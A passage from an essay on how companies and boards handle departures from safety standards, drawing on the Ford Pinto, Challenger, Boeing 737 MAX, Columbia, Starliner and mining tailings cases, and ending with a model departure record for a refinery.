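| 1 in 20,000 | $1 million | $5 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

At 1 in 1,000, the British rule gives the same answer as an ordinary comparison that counts everyone's losses. The answers differ at 1 in 5,000, where the safeguard costs twice the expected loss but the British rule still requires the company to install it. Similarly, the cost in Ford's rollover memorandum was 2.8 times the benefit. That is a good argument against a regulation under an ordinary comparison, but a British employer might not have persuaded a court that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

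Multiplying expected harm by two or three is a crude correction, but it errs in favour of people who have no part in the decision. Economists can object that a company that spends $40 million to avoid $20 million of expected harm might have saved more lives by spending the money elsewhere. The objection is fair if the estimates are accurate and the company would spend the money on another safeguard. Neither is likely, because the people who estimate the risk often have reasons to guess low, and a company that refuses a safeguard usually keeps the money.

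### How the figures go wrong

Engineers can usually estimate the cost of a part much more accurately than anyone can estimate the harm it will prevent. The United States later adopted a rear-impact standard for fuel systems, and government evaluators studied its effects twice. They estimated the cost at $8.50 a car in 1983 and $9.70 in 1990. In the first study, they concluded that the standard prevented 400 deaths a year, but in the second they found that it had reduced fires without affecting deaths. The evaluators had years of crash records, while Ford's managers in 1971 had a handful of tests. A board paper that compares a cost of $40.2 million with a risk of 1 in 1,000 does not show that the cost may be wrong by a tenth and the risk by a factor of ten.

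The company's own loss is also capped, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. If the company in the example were worth $500 million, its expected loss would be at most $5 million, however many people an accident might kill. A small company can therefore have less financial reason than a large one to prevent a very large accident. If insurance covered $400 million of the company's loss, the expected loss would fall to at most $1 million, and the company would have less reason to pay for a safeguard that didn't affect its premium. An insurer could restore some of that incentive by inspecting the plant and charging more if the safeguard were missing.

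Many estimates leave out the harm that could occur during a delay. If the invented company waits a year to buy its safeguard, it saves about $2 million in interest at 5 percent. It also runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $2 million that offsets the saving, so it has no financial reason to hurry. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $10 million for that year. Ford's engineers counted the $10.9 million that waiting until 1976 would save, but not the fires that might occur before then. An AI company can make a similar mistake if it counts the revenue it would lose by pausing development but ignores the harm it might avoid.

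The people who want a project often supply the cost figures, which can be biased even if nobody is dishonest. Ford's engineers first assumed that meeting the proposed standard would require moving the fuel tank on every model and rebuilding much of the rear floor. After seven crash tests, they thought this was probably unnecessary. First estimates of a safeguard's cost can easily be too high, because nobody has yet looked for a cheap version, and a manager who dislikes the safeguard has little reason to pay for tests that might find one. Opponents of a project have biases too. The plaintiffs in the Pinto case offered prices for a rubber bladder and for a tank within a tank, but witnesses disagreed about whether the bladder was feasible, and no carmaker had used the tank within a tank, according to Danley.

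### Should companies put a price on safety?

Schwartz thought some such calculation was unavoidable. Engineers can always make a $2,000 car a little safer for another $10, and if they never stop, few people will be able to afford it. He pointed out that Ford's savings on the fuel system helped keep the Pinto's price down, and that only 53 percent of owners responded when Ford recalled the car for a safety repair. He suggested that the others may have made a rough cost-benefit judgement of their own, although some had probably just not got round to it.

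If companies are going to make these trade-offs anyway, it is better that they write them down, because others can't check an executive's unrecorded feeling that a part is too expensive. Anyone who reads Ford's rollover memorandum can object to the $200,000 it assigns to each death and redo the calculation with another figure.

Critics reply that a calculation can make a decision look objective when someone has already made it for other reasons. The invented company breaks even at a yearly risk of 1 in 500. A manager who suspects that the true figure is 1 in 400 has to understate it only slightly to get the answer he wants, and the directors would find it almost impossible to catch him. Critics also object on moral grounds to a company accepting a risk for other people, even if some people would accept it themselves in return for a cheaper car. Richard Grimshaw, for example, was a passenger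 and had not chosen the Pinto.

Written calculations can also hurt a company in court. The jury in the Pinto case awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Page reports that the jurors chose the punitive figure because they believed Ford had saved that much by putting off the improvement. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

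California law was not consistent on this. Two weeks before the case went to the jury, the state's supreme court had approved a test for design defects that encourages manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. Ford asked the judge to let the jury apply such a test. The judge refused, and the jury instead considered whether the Pinto was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

In 1999 another jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion over a fuel-tank fire, though the punitive part was later reduced to about $1 billion. Danley cites a New York Times report on the case headlined "Paper Trail Haunts GM After It Loses Injury Suit". But juries don't always punish such companies. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto. *Is Pinto Criminal?* (Epstein, 1980) describes so much hostile publicity that the court moved the trial to another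 town, where the jury still acquitted Ford. The prosecution had to prove a crime, and much of the case concerned how Ford handled its recall.

These verdicts are weak evidence that the calculations themselves anger jurors. They are famous because they were large, and they don't show how juries treat similar companies that did not write down such calculations. The Grimshaw jury also heard that Ford knew from its own tests that the tank was vulnerable and could have fixed it for a few dollars, which alone might have angered the jurors.

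Lawyers who defend manufacturers have a broader view, and they clearly think the danger is real. They told Schwartz that they avoid any hint that money influenced the design and argue almost anything else, such as that the safer design would have made the product less useful, that competitors used the same design, or that the victim had misused the product. A company that follows their example will keep costs out of its safety papers, so its directors will not see one of the main reasons for a departure. GM's employees went further and took no notes at safety meetings, because they thought the company's lawyers disapproved.

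The Court of Appeal had a good reason to allow punitive damages. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix a defect, and punitive damages make that choice less attractive. In the invented example, they would bring the company's $2 billion loss closer to the $10 billion that everyone loses in total. But they do this badly if they are awarded because a written analysis exists, since a company that honestly counted everyone's losses might then pay more than one that never considered them.

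The danger may have lessened since 1981. In 2003 the US Supreme Court tightened the limits on punitive damages, set aside another large judgment against Ford, and sent that case back to California. There, in *Romo v. Ford Motor*, the California Court of Appeal had to re-examine the reasoning of the Pinto decision.

On balance, companies should write these calculations down and count everyone's losses. Such a paper might still anger a jury, but the company could explain that it had applied the law's test of negligence. A paper that compared the cost of a safeguard with the likely cost of settling with the victims' families would be much harder to defend. If a company would be ashamed to show a jury that comparison, it should not base a decision on it.

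### What should a board ask about a figure?

Directors rarely have the time or skill to redo an estimate, but they can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the refinery managers who want to test valves every twenty-four months expect to save $6 million a year, and an explosion would cost everyone affected a total of $3 billion. The change is worth making only if it adds less than 1 in 500 to the yearly chance of an explosion. The head of process safety may not know whether the true increase is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000, but he may be able to say whether he is confident that it is below 1 in 500. If he isn't, the directors should not treat the $6 million as a reason to approve the change.

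Directors should also ask for two totals, one for the company's losses and one for everyone's, with the expected number of deaths stated separately. When the totals support different choices, as they do for the invented plant at 1 in 1,000, the directors are deciding whether other people should bear a risk so that the company can save money. They may not notice this if they see only one total.

Someone who gains nothing from the project should check the estimates of both cost and probability. For a large departure, the board could pay an outside engineer to check them. The directors can also ask what the managers' bonuses and deadlines depend on. At Ford, any addition to the Pinto counted against a price limit of $2,000 and a weight limit of 2,000 pounds, so even a cheap part made someone's target harder to meet.

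If managers propose to wait, the paper should state the expected harm for each year of waiting next to the saving. It should also price both partial and complete safeguards, since managers can make a standard look unaffordable by pricing only the most expensive way to meet it. One of the cheapest fixes for the Pinto was a shield between the fuel tank and the bolts that could puncture it, which would have cost $2.35 a car. In 1978 Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars and fit them with a plastic shield in the same place.

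## What power do safety staff have over the decision?

A head of safety can object that a cost estimate leaves out most of the risk, but whether this changes the decision depends on what managers must do in response. Companies can give safety staff four degrees of power: to advise, to have their dissent recorded, to appeal to the board, and to veto.

Suppose the managers of a refinery want to test valves every twenty-four months. If the head of process safety can only advise, he tells the plant manager what he thinks and the manager decides. This arrangement costs almost nothing and leaves responsibility with the person who runs the plant. But the manager can ignore the advice without giving a reason, and the directors may learn only that he consulted the safety department.

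A company can also require the manager to record the objection and answer it in writing. This takes a few hours, and an injured person's lawyers may later use the record against the company. The record is useless if nobody above the manager reads it, or if the safety head words the objection too mildly for readers to recognize it as one.

Safety staff with a right of appeal can take a dispute past the plant manager to the board's safety committee. The directors then have to spend time on it, and the decision is put on hold. People seldom use this right because they must go on working for the boss they went over.

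A veto lets a safety officer stop a departure from a voluntary standard by refusing to sign off on it. The officer may block harmless departures as well as dangerous ones, and the veto works only if the officer is willing to refuse people who control the officer's pay.

### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which were stacks of steel segments with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed how NASA decided to launch.

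The designers expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. But a 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and in 1981 gas damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight. Engineers then worked out how much damage to expect and how much a ring could survive. At one stage they predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and knew that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of about 5 percent. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

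In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. Gas got past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. A booster joint had less than a second to seal. After the flight, Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back. At 100°F (38°C) it stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

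O-ring damage had also been more common on colder flights. According to the Rogers Commission, O-rings suffered heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol made this comparison before the launch. They looked only at the flights with damage, one of which was at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter.

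On a flight in April 1985, gas began to eat into the second ring in another type of joint, at the booster's nozzle, because the first ring never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which marks a problem serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for every later flight. NASA's rules required Marshall to report the constraint to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but it did not. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and Thiokol proposed closing this one although nobody had fixed it. A Thiokol engineer's explanation to the commission was "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed anyway. The papers for Challenger's readiness reviews mention neither the constraint nor the O-rings.

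On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening the company held a telephone conference with NASA. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could kill people. He now argued that cold would slow the O-rings, but he had no figures for how likely they were to fail. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

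Marshall's managers disliked this advice. One said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might delay the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes.

Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it. Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night his team had slipped into trying to prove that it would fail, and could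 not.

When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Bob Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who had called the engineers together that afternoon, did not confront his superiors that night. Ten years later he said he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing. He understood that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F (4°C), and he doubted even that. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would barely cool during several hours of extreme cold. On Mulloy's narrow reading, a launch in freezing weather needed no waiver.

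Neither Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, nor Jesse Moore, the senior NASA official responsible for the launch, heard about the dispute. Early that evening a Marshall manager had recommended alerting Aldrich, but the manager's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11.30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about ice and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the question belonged at his level and that he and his colleagues had resolved it. The launch director, who had not been told either, testified that he would never have launched below 53°F if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but the Rogers Commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the people deciding had known all the facts.

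NASA's safety staff had no part in the decision to launch Challenger. Nobody invited them to the call the night before, and none of them was on the team that managed the countdown. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across NASA, but the Rogers Commission found that his staff devoted only about a third of one person's time to the shuttle's safety and reliability.

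Thiokol had something close to a veto, since Marshall was unwilling to launch over its objection. But the engineers who best understood the danger could only advise the company on whether to object.

### How departures become normal

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to keep flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. Each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA lowered its standards a little. The commission also blamed Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems rather than pass them on.

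As Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the same history differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that this was part of the trouble. She had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. When engineers found damage, they studied it, calculated a safety margin and formally accepted the risk. The accepted damage then became the baseline for judging the next case. After several rounds, a seal that was never supposed to burn could burn quite badly without anyone thinking they had abandoned a standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

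Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that she had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. In his view, managers simply overruled engineers who knew better. The documents give him some support, because they show that some people working on the O-rings had not come to see the damage as normal. In October 1985 Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!", and he told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until the joint was fixed.

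But Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in ordinary weather, despite the damage. He objected when the forecast was outside the range of conditions on past flights. Vaughan's account therefore seems to explain the years before 1985 better, while Perrow's seems to better explain the night before the launch.

A veto helps most in the situation Perrow describes, where safety staff see a danger and managers want to go ahead. If the safety staff have gradually accepted the danger too, they will not use the veto. The company then needs someone who has not followed the problem from year to year and will compare present practice with the original standard. In 1985 such a person might have asked why the space shuttle was flying with a calculated allowance for burned seals in a joint that was meant to keep gas away from them.

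### Pressure inside Boeing

Some Boeing employees have a kind of veto because they can refuse to find that a design meets the rules. The FAA authorises them to approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf, but Boeing pays them.

In November 2016, while seeking approval for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed more than 520 of these employees. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), 39 percent of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. Those figures imply that roughly 160 people had felt such pressure repeatedly. In a letter to colleagues, DeFazio and Larsen, two of the committee's leading Democrats, added that 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

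Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. More than 80 percent were also confident that they could address such concerns, Business Insider reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. These answers do not contradict the others, because an employee can know where to complain and still fear the result. The survey measured employees' perceptions, and the published figures do not show how often pressure changed an approval. The figures are still troubling, because a signature on a design approval does not show whether the employee was pressured.

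Appeals to the top of the company did not work well either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged Boeing in the summer of 2018 to stop production temporarily because he thought the pace was unsafe. He took his concerns to the head of the 737 programme and eventually to the general counsel, the chief executive and the board. Boeing did not slow the line until April 2019, after the second crash. Muilenburg said the company had looked into the concerns and reported back to Pierson, who denied that it ever had. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. His case therefore shows little about whether he was right, but it does show that a right to write to the board gives staff little power if nobody has to reply.

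After the crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel included FAA officials and people from airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (February 2024) contains their 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

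The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the employees who act for the FAA, which left fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. But managers could still punish them through salary or the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. A manager might also have to investigate a safety report from within his own chain of command. Many employees did not know which reporting system to use. They doubted that the company's Speak Up portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone tracked and resolved the concerns that managers heard.

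These findings rest mainly on interviews, and the panel rarely said how many people held a view, so readers can't use them to estimate how common retaliation was. The FAA nevertheless agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* reported that Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

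### Who hires and pays the head of safety?

A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss has to consider whether each objection could get him fired. Many companies address a similar problem in accounting by having a committee of directors approve the appointment, pay and removal of the chief internal auditor. A board safety committee could do the same for the head of safety. The drawback is that executives may stop inviting him to the informal conversations in which projects take shape.

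The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of the programmes it checked, with a head who reported directly to the agency's Administrator. NASA created the office and hired its head from the aerospace company Martin Marietta. The commission also proposed a safety advisory panel that would report to the shuttle's manager. NASA instead had the panel report to the new safety chief. According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, NASA officials said this would make the panel more independent. These changes did not prevent the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and NASA then reformed its safety organisation again.

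At Boeing, the chief aerospace safety officer reported to the chief engineer at the time of the panel's review. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. Such a small share is unlikely to outweigh a delivery target. It may matter more that safety staff's own bonuses do not depend on delivery dates, since these staff may have to cause a delay.

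Private sessions with directors are easy to arrange, and Boeing's safety committee already allows them. They work best as a fixed item at every meeting, because a safety officer who has to ask for one signals that something is wrong. The directors could ask what the officer has objected to since they last met and how each dispute ended. But if they meet only the head of safety, they hear only one person's view. If Thiokol's directors had spoken to Lund at midnight, he would have told them that he supported the launch. They would have had to speak to Boisjoly as well to hear the case against it.

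Anonymous channels, which some AI companies have also set up, can let more junior staff raise concerns. They protect the sender poorly when only three engineers know about a fault, because the description of the fault reveals who sent it. Investigators may also be unable to ask the sender questions. At a minimum, someone outside the sender's reporting line should investigate, and the company should post an answer where the sender can read it.

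### Do people speak up, and does the law protect them?

In a 2003 study of 40 employees by Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, 85 percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. They commonly feared being seen as troublemakers or thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, and the concerns ranged far beyond safety.

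Employees who speak up often suffer for it. In a 2010 study of how major corporate frauds in the United States came to light, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales reported that 82 percent of the employees publicly named as whistleblowers said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. People who expose a fraud publicly probably fare worse than those who object to a design in a meeting, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary safety disputes. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that directors should worry if nobody uses their company's reporting system.

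American law has no general protection for employees who report that a lawful practice is dangerous. Congress has instead passed separate laws for different industries. In aviation, the law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of FAA rules or other federal law on aviation safety. An engineer who reports that a design is dangerous even though it meets every rule has a weaker claim. The law for the car industry is broader because it covers reports of defects, and a car can be defective without breaking any specific standard. That law would have suited an engineer worried about GM's ignition switch in 2004, but Congress did not pass it until 2012.

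The general workplace-safety law covers a refinery worker's complaints about hazards to workers, but he has only thirty days to report retaliation and cannot sue under that law himself if the government declines to. Under any statute, protection also depends on whether the agency has time to act, as OceanGate's director of marine operations learned after the company dismissed him over the Titan.

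British law suits voluntary standards better than American law does because it protects workers who raise safety concerns even if no one has broken a law. Since 1998 it has covered workers who disclose, in the public interest, a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger. A British safety officer who objected to testing valves every twenty-four months could rely on it even if no rule set an interval. An American company could offer similar protection by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for an honest safety objection, even to something lawful.

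All these laws work mainly by compensating people after an employer has mistreated them. They do not require a manager to listen to an objection or pass it on to a director.

### Should safety staff have a veto?

Opponents of a veto worry that other managers will stop judging safety for themselves. If a refinery cannot change its valve tests without the safety head's signature, the plant manager may focus on getting the signature instead of on whether the change is safe. Something like this happened before the Challenger launch. Marshall's director knew that some people at Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F. He testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen a document, signed by a Thiokol manager, indicating that the temperature would not be a significant problem.

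Signing can also become routine. A safety head who must approve 800 waivers a year handles three or four every working day, and after a few months he will probably read most of them quickly. Mulloy's repeated waivers show how easily an exception becomes a normal step before launch. Managers may also learn to describe a departure as something that needs no signature.

Safety staff have biases too. People will blame the safety head for an explosion but rarely for stopping a useful project, so he has reason to refuse too often. Suppose he blocks ten departures from the standard in a year, each refusal costs the company $3 million, and nine of the departures would have been harmless. The refusals are still worthwhile if the tenth departure would have caused an accident costing more than $30 million. If it would only have damaged a pump, the company has wasted most of the money.

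These are good arguments against a final veto over every departure, but they are much weaker against a temporary hold on the few departures that could kill many people. Under a hold, the company keeps following the standard until a more senior person or the board overrules the objection in writing and gives reasons. The safety head cannot end a project alone, and the manager remains responsible because someone in management must still make the decision. The refinery would keep testing its valves every twelve months while the directors considered the matter, and the company would forgo $500,000 a month in savings.

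A hold also puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to depart from the standard, where Lund thought it belonged. They have to show that the departure is safe. The objector only has to give a serious reason for doubt, which Boisjoly could have done without any figures.

Waiting would have done NASA little harm. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested delaying until about noon or the afternoon. Mulloy's remark about April concerned a permanent rule against launching below 53°F, which NASA did not need to settle that night. A hold would have let NASA wait for warmer weather and argue about the rule afterwards.

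The head of safety should not be the only person who can place a hold. Lund had the rank to stop the launch, but he changed his mind within half an hour under pressure from his customer and colleagues, while Boisjoly and Thompson did not change theirs. If any two senior engineers at Thiokol could have placed a hold, Mason could not have ended the argument by telling Lund to change hats. Someone would have had to ask Aldrich or Moore to overrule the engineers.

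## How can a company make departures a formal decision?

Some organisations make anyone who wants to depart from a standard apply for permission, because nobody can place a hold on a departure that never comes up for a decision. NASA has published unusually detailed rules for such requests, which it rewrote after losing a second space shuttle. Mining companies have had a voluntary standard with similar features since 2020.

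### NASA's waivers before the Columbia accident

During the shuttle Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which pictures existed. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and NASA launched the next shuttle before resolving the problem.

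NASA already had a waiver system. It listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Many waivers were unavoidable because some parts, such as the wings, can't have a backup. But more than 36 percent of the waivers, over 1,100, had not been reviewed in ten years. Engineers may have had good reasons when they wrote them, but the shuttles had aged and flown many times since.

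The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, in a report by Graham Warwick for FlightGlobal.

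### The rules NASA adopted

By 2007 NASA had divided the job among three "technical authorities", for engineering, safety and health. The chart in NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* shows their authority coming from the head of the agency through a separate line from that of programme managers.

Under NASA's *NID 7120.148*, an interim directive on managing space projects, a project must meet every requirement set by a higher level of the agency unless someone formally grants relief. A request for relief must include the reasons, a risk evaluation and supporting material. At the Ames research centre in California, NASA's *APR 8735.2* also directs requesters to assess the risk that would remain under a waiver. Whoever submits a request must inform the next level of management. The organisation that set the requirement normally decides, so a project manager cannot waive a rule from headquarters.

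The directive also covers narrow reading and rewriting, the two forms of departure that are hardest for a board to see. If a project's engineers think a requirement does not apply to them, someone authorized by the requirement's owner must agree, and the approval goes on file. If they want to change the text for everyone, they must apply to the office responsible for the document. A company could easily copy both rules. Under the first rule, the refinery engineer who took "each valve" to exclude the valves on a standby unit would have needed approval for that reading.

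When a decision endangers people, the programme's manager formally accepts the risk, but only if the technical authority agrees that it is acceptable and the people who will bear it, or their representatives, consent. Astronauts can give that consent, and a refinery could ask its workers' representatives, but it has no simple way to ask nearby residents.

A member of a NASA team who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. A dissent goes to at least two levels of management above the decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint paper stating the facts they agree on, each side's position and their recommendations. Management must answer in writing, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. Under this rule, Marshall's managers could not have kept the dispute over Challenger's O-rings to themselves.

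NASA did not adopt everything that the Columbia investigators proposed. The many offices that own the requirements kept the power to grant waivers. Programmes may still fund the technical authorities that check them, provided that nobody can use the way the money is routed to influence those authorities. A project's manager must also agree to the appointment of the project's chief engineer. These compromises keep the engineers close to the work, but depend on managers not using the influence they have.

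### The Starliner test flight

These rules did not prevent a serious failure in 2024, when NASA sent two astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and the crew temporarily lost full control. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which were uncrewed. NASA had accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the agency's investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

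Some of the 66 people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's head of engineering described the same reversal after Challenger. One interviewee compared opposing the programme's view to "pushing a rock uphill". For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the official launch date was no more than six months away. A date that close makes it hard to ask for a year of new tests.

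The astronauts' return went better. After weeks of bitter meetings, NASA brought Starliner home empty, and the two astronauts came back months later in another spacecraft. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent, leaving no backup for one axis of control, so the people who had objected to putting a crew aboard had been worried about a real danger. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's head in December 2025, blamed the agency's leaders as well as Boeing and said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

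According to *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), NASA's outside safety panel said an effective technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. The panel worried that staff losses and uncertain budgets were putting NASA's oversight at risk. A company could weaken its oversight in the same way if it created an independent safety office and then cut the office's staff.

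### The mining industry's standard

Tailings are the waste left after a mine extracts metal from ore. Companies often store them as wet sludge behind dams. In January 2019 a tailings dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people, according to *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report*. The council, an industry body known as the ICMM, then worked with the United Nations Environment Programme and a group of investors to convene the process that produced the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020).

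Each company must appoint at least one accountable executive, who answers directly to the chief executive on tailings safety and communicates regularly with the board. This executive can delegate tasks but not accountability. The directors must document how they hold the executive to account, which should make it harder for them to say later that they thought someone else was in charge.

The rule for existing dams is a good model for departures. If a company says it cannot upgrade an old dam to the new design criteria, the engineer responsible for the dam must determine that the upgrade is not viable, and independent reviewers must examine that conclusion. The accountable executive must then approve other measures to make a failure less likely and less harmful, until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

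The engineer must also write a periodic "Deviance Accountability Report" on how all the changes to a dam, taken together, have affected its risk. BP had no comparable report at Texas City.

The standard has weak points. Independent reviewers report to the accountable executive, whose decisions they are checking, rather than to the directors. The responsible engineer may be a company employee. An earlier draft would have required the board or senior management to order extra safeguards at the most dangerous existing dams and publish the reasons for the decision. In comments released by the Global Tailings Review (2020), one mining company objected that this was an "open ended disclosure requirement". The final version requires the accountable executive to explain and document such decisions, but companies need only publish summaries of the main findings from their safety reviews.

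ICMM members promised to meet the standard by August 2023 at tailings facilities whose failure would have "extreme" or "very high" consequences, and by August 2025 at the rest. By the second deadline, 67 percent of their 836 facilities conformed fully and the others partially, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance* (2025). Over 80 percent of the facilities in the two highest-consequence classes conformed fully, so up to a fifth of those still did not, two years after their deadline. The ICMM said full conformance had proved more complex than it expected.

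These figures come from the companies' own disclosures. According to UNEP's announcement, the new Global Tailings Management Institute will oversee independent audits and certification. Many companies outside the ICMM have promised less. The Church of England's pensions board, an investor that campaigns on tailings, counted 126 smaller mining companies that had not confirmed they would adopt the standard.

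### Comply or explain

Britain's code of corporate governance, which covers matters such as whether one person may be both chief executive and chair, uses a lighter method. A listed company may depart from a provision if it explains why in its annual report. The explanation should give the background, the reason and the effect. If the departure is temporary, the company should also say when it expects to comply.

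Publishing the reasons for a departure costs little and lets investors judge them, but nobody has to approve them. In a 2010 study of 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004, Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found that compliance with the UK's corporate governance code had risen, but that many companies that departed from it gave standard, uninformative explanations. Investors who dislike an explanation can also sell their shares more easily than people who live below a dam can move away.

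The OECD's 2012 guidance on process safety is more general. It covers leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence and action, largely through questions that leaders should ask themselves. A company that follows it still has to design its own procedure for departures.

### A model departure record

A company could combine the best parts of these systems in a one-page record. Suppose a refinery's relief valves are due for their yearly test in March 2027. Testing them would require shutting down the cracking unit, and the plant manager wants to wait for a shutdown already planned for September.

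| Part of the record | Invented entry | Closest real model |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | The 36 valves on the cracking unit will go 18 months between tests. The standard is 12. | NASA's waiver request |
| Reason | An extra shutdown in March would cost $4 million. | NASA, comply or explain |
| Cheaper partial compliance | Testing the six valves on the main column in March, without a shutdown, would cost $500,000. | None |
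| Safety head's view, in his own words | "I object. Two valves of this type stuck last year at 14 months. If we test the six on the main column in March, I will withdraw the objection." | NASA's formal dissent |
| Worst realistic harm | An explosion that kills 20 people, some of them outside the fence, and costs everyone $3 billion in total | Mining's consequence classes |
| Added risk of that harm | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the six months | NASA's risk evaluation |
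| Safeguards until the test | Lower operating pressure, and no temporary offices near the unit | Mining's rule for old dams |
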